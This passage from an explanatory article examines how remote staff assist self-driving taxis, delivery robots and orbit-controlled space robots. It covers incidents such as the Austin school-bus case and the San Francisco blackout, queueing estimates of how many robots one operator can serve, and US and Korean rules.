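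These agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they have to grasp an unfamiliar scene within seconds, the same difficulty drivers have when they look up from a film.

The requests also change as the cars improve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation takes over the work designers understand and leaves people with the rest.

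Tesla uses traded control only as a last resort, after staff have tried everything else, such as a new waypoint or a short nudge. Before a person can take over, the car must be stopped or nearly stopped, the software must check the connection and the car's condition, and the automated driving system must grant access. The person can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour.

The speed limit makes signal delays less dangerous. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4 metres at 30 miles per hour but only 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour.

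Tesla's software can also reject a human takeover. This is easier to justify in a stationary car than in a moving robot arm because the car usually stays where it is, though it would be much harder to justify if the car had stopped on a level crossing.

Waymo has something similar for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used this outside training.

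### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows a gap in this protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

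A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the car requested help because its software hadn't determined what the bus was doing, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car's ability to reject advice therefore protects people least when it most needs that advice. In cases like this, the car could stay where it is until a second agent confirms that it may go.

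The agent who made the mistake was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain it. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, since Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local one. It also asks whether a slow connection had left the agent with an outdated picture. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Advice also can't help if the car doesn't detect that it needs any. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nothing prompts a car to ask for advice when it mistakes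 a closed lane for an open one, and since no agent is watching, nobody is likely to notice the mistake in time.

Remote staff can still help after a collision. According to a second NTSB account, a remote agent called the emergency services after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

### How much help do the taxis get?

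All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, partly because the cars resolve most requests themselves.

Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time, 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week between them, which comes to

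$$\frac{70 \times 168 \times 60}{400{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes per ride}$$

Even if the agents were busy every minute, they could spend only 1.8 minutes on an average ride. The true figure must be lower, because agents also wait for requests, check whether cars are clean and deal with collisions. So they can't be guiding the cars for most of each trip. But 1.8 minutes is enough for several short answers per ride, so requests could still be common.

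### The robot that drives 99.2% of the way

Delivery robots on pavements travel slowly and can usually stop without much danger, so one person can look after more of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the delivery platform's robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention.

The figure comes from an announcement by Woowa Brothers, the company that runs Baemin, not from a study. It measures distance, although the headline refers to journeys. In *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, Rojas (2026) also writes that remote staff steer the robot through every crossing, but that detail isn't in the newspaper report Rojas cites for the figure.

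The robots drive themselves, and the monitoring system gives an operator a specific task when a robot needs help. Lee doesn't report what the operator can see, whether the operator steers or only advises, or what a robot does if the connection fails, so it is unclear whether this is traded control or remote advice.

The share of distance also doesn't show how often people are needed. The robots travel about 7,000 kilometres a month, so 0.8% is roughly 56 kilometres, which could be a few long interventions or thousands of short ones. The table assumes 2 kilometres of driving per delivery and one operator covering the whole fleet for the service's 14 hours a day.

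| Distance covered in each intervention | Interventions per month | Interventions per 100 deliveries | Time between calls to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5,600 | 160 | 4.5 minutes |
| 100 m | 560 | 16 | 45 minutes |
| 1 km | 56 | 1.6 | 7.5 hours |

All three rows are consistent with the 99.2% figure. In the first row, a delivery needs help more than once on average, and the operator can barely look away. In the last row, the operator might get one or two calls in a whole day.

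Human help doesn't always reduce the share of the distance that a robot covers on its own. Suppose a robot waits two minutes at a crossing until a person confirms that the road is clear, then crosses by itself. The person has made the decision that matters most for safety, but the robot has still covered 100% of the distance on its own.

Two other figures from Woowa Brothers are more useful. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their level at the start, in February 2025, and one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots instead of two or three. These figures are consistent, since eight times two or three is 16 to 24. But the company gives only the relative change in interventions, so readers can't tell whether they fell from eight per delivery to one or from 0.8 to 0.1.

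The company credits the improvement to its monitoring system, which used to require operators to watch every robot continuously and now calls them only when needed. This demands much less of the operators' attention, but the robots, like Waymo's cars, then depend on software to detect problems.

### How many robots can one person serve?

The answer depends on how often a robot needs help and how long the help takes. Suppose a delivery robot works for an average of $T = 30$ minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes an average of $s = 1.5$ minutes. The robot then needs a person for 1.5 minutes out of every 31.5. If the requests came one after another without overlapping, one person could serve

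$$N = \frac{T+s}{s} = \frac{31.5}{1.5} = 21 \text{ robots}$$

In practice, some requests overlap. If one robot gets stuck while the operator is helping another, it has to wait. Let $w$ be the average wait and $b$ the share of time the operator is busy. Each of the $N$ robots makes one request every $T + w + s$ minutes, and the operator completes $b/s$ requests per minute. These two rates have to match, so

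$$w = \frac{N s}{b} - T - s$$

A standard queueing model gives $b$ if robots get stuck at random, independently of each other, and interventions vary in length. The calculation starts with $I_0 = 1$ and applies $I_n = 1 + n\,\frac{s}{T}\,I_{n-1}$ for each $n$ up to $N$, the number of robots. Then $b = 1 - 1/I_N$.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 20 seconds |
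| 10 | 46% | 58 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| 20 | 84% | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| 25 | 95% | 8 minutes |

With 20 robots, the operator still has some free time, but a robot that needs 90 seconds of help waits more than four minutes to get it. The average wait is more than four times as long as with 10 robots. Whether this is acceptable depends on the job, since a robot carrying groceries can wait that long at the edge of a pavement but a car can't stay that long in a traffic lane.

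In Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, two executives of Coco Robotics, another delivery company, consider a service unusable if one person watches ten robots and a single stalled robot adds five minutes to all the other orders. They have a business to promote, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

Fewer or shorter interventions would reduce the wait without hiring anyone. The operator would be busy for about half as long if the robots got stuck half as often, or if each intervention took half the time. Shortening interventions is a practical reason to brief the operator well. A pool of operators also helps, because a robot can go to another operator when one is busy.

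### When every robot asks at once

In the model, robots get stuck independently, but a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update can stop them all at once. If all 20 robots request help in the same minute, the average wait is 14 minutes and the last robot waits 28.5 minutes. Pooling operators doesn't solve this, because with five operators and 100 robots, each operator still has 20 requests to handle.

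In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

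In normal conditions, asking for confirmation does little harm and may prevent a mistake. Waymo had introduced the practice when its fleet was much smaller and kept it as the fleet grew. This caution was reasonable for a single car, but hundreds of cars acting this way blocked the streets. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that they also got in the way of emergency services in what Waymo's representative called a "small number of instances". Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

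Answering the requests in order may not clear the streets either. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. If the first car in the queue is stuck behind the tenth, helping it first achieves nothing. Someone has to look at the whole street to decide which car should move first, which is hard if the system treats every request separately.

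After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so that they could decide more for themselves. This reduces the number of requests to remote staff, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of taxis on offer. Reducing the number of taxis helps most before requests spike, because a company can't immediately take a taxi off the road when it is carrying a passenger.

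### Robots on Earth, operators in orbit

Full traded control is easier to find in space research. In the Surface Avatar experiments, which the German Aerospace Center runs with the European Space Agency, astronauts on the International Space Station command robots in a mock-up of a Martian landscape at a laboratory near Munich. The experiments are meant to prepare for missions in which a crew in orbit uses robots on the surface of the Moon or Mars.

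The astronaut has a screen, a joystick and a device that lets them feel the forces on the robot. They can steer the robot's arm directly, or choose a task such as picking up an object and leave the movements to the robot. The astronaut decides when lower-level control passes to the robot and back during a job. In the 1990s, Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted people to be able to trade control with space robots in this way.

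This choice also affects what happens if the connection drops. If the astronaut is steering, the arm has to stop safely by itself. If the robot is carrying out a task, it could finish the current step and then wait.

Surface Avatar shows that one person can combine several levels of autonomy over a real link from orbit. It is much weaker evidence about everyday work, because the sessions are short and planned, and engineers are in the building with the robots. The taxi companies provide stronger evidence about everyday work, with millions of miles of routine driving, but their operations involve almost no direct steering by people.

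Some humanoid robots also have remote operators, but the operators may be there to teach the robot rather than to help when it gets stuck. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by teleoperation to record training data for humanoids. His work doesn't show how often a humanoid serving coffee to customers would need a person's help.

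### What the rules require

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. In 2023, a group of vehicle companies wrote a guideline that limits remote staff to giving information and advice and leaves the driving to the vehicle. Aurora follows the guideline, and Waymo had an outside firm audit its remote assistance against it in 2025. Some binding rules apply to particular places or companies. California requires training for remote staff, and Zoox operates under a federal exemption that permits remote guidance if the company trains its staff and reports to the regulator.

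In 2022, South Korea's government stopped requiring a member of staff to accompany delivery robots during trials, Lee Junhyung reports in *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*. Without that change, one person could hardly oversee 20 robots.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how long signals take to reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The companies that disclosed their delays reported one-way averages between 80 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo's is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

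These differences matter a great deal for remote driving, but for remote advice they are small compared with the time a person takes to understand the question. If an answer takes five seconds, sending the question to the Philippines instead of Michigan adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. During the San Francisco power cut, the delays came from requests waiting in a queue, not from transmission time. A reporting rule would be more informative if it covered how often vehicles ask for help, how long they wait when many ask at once, and how often the answer is wrong.
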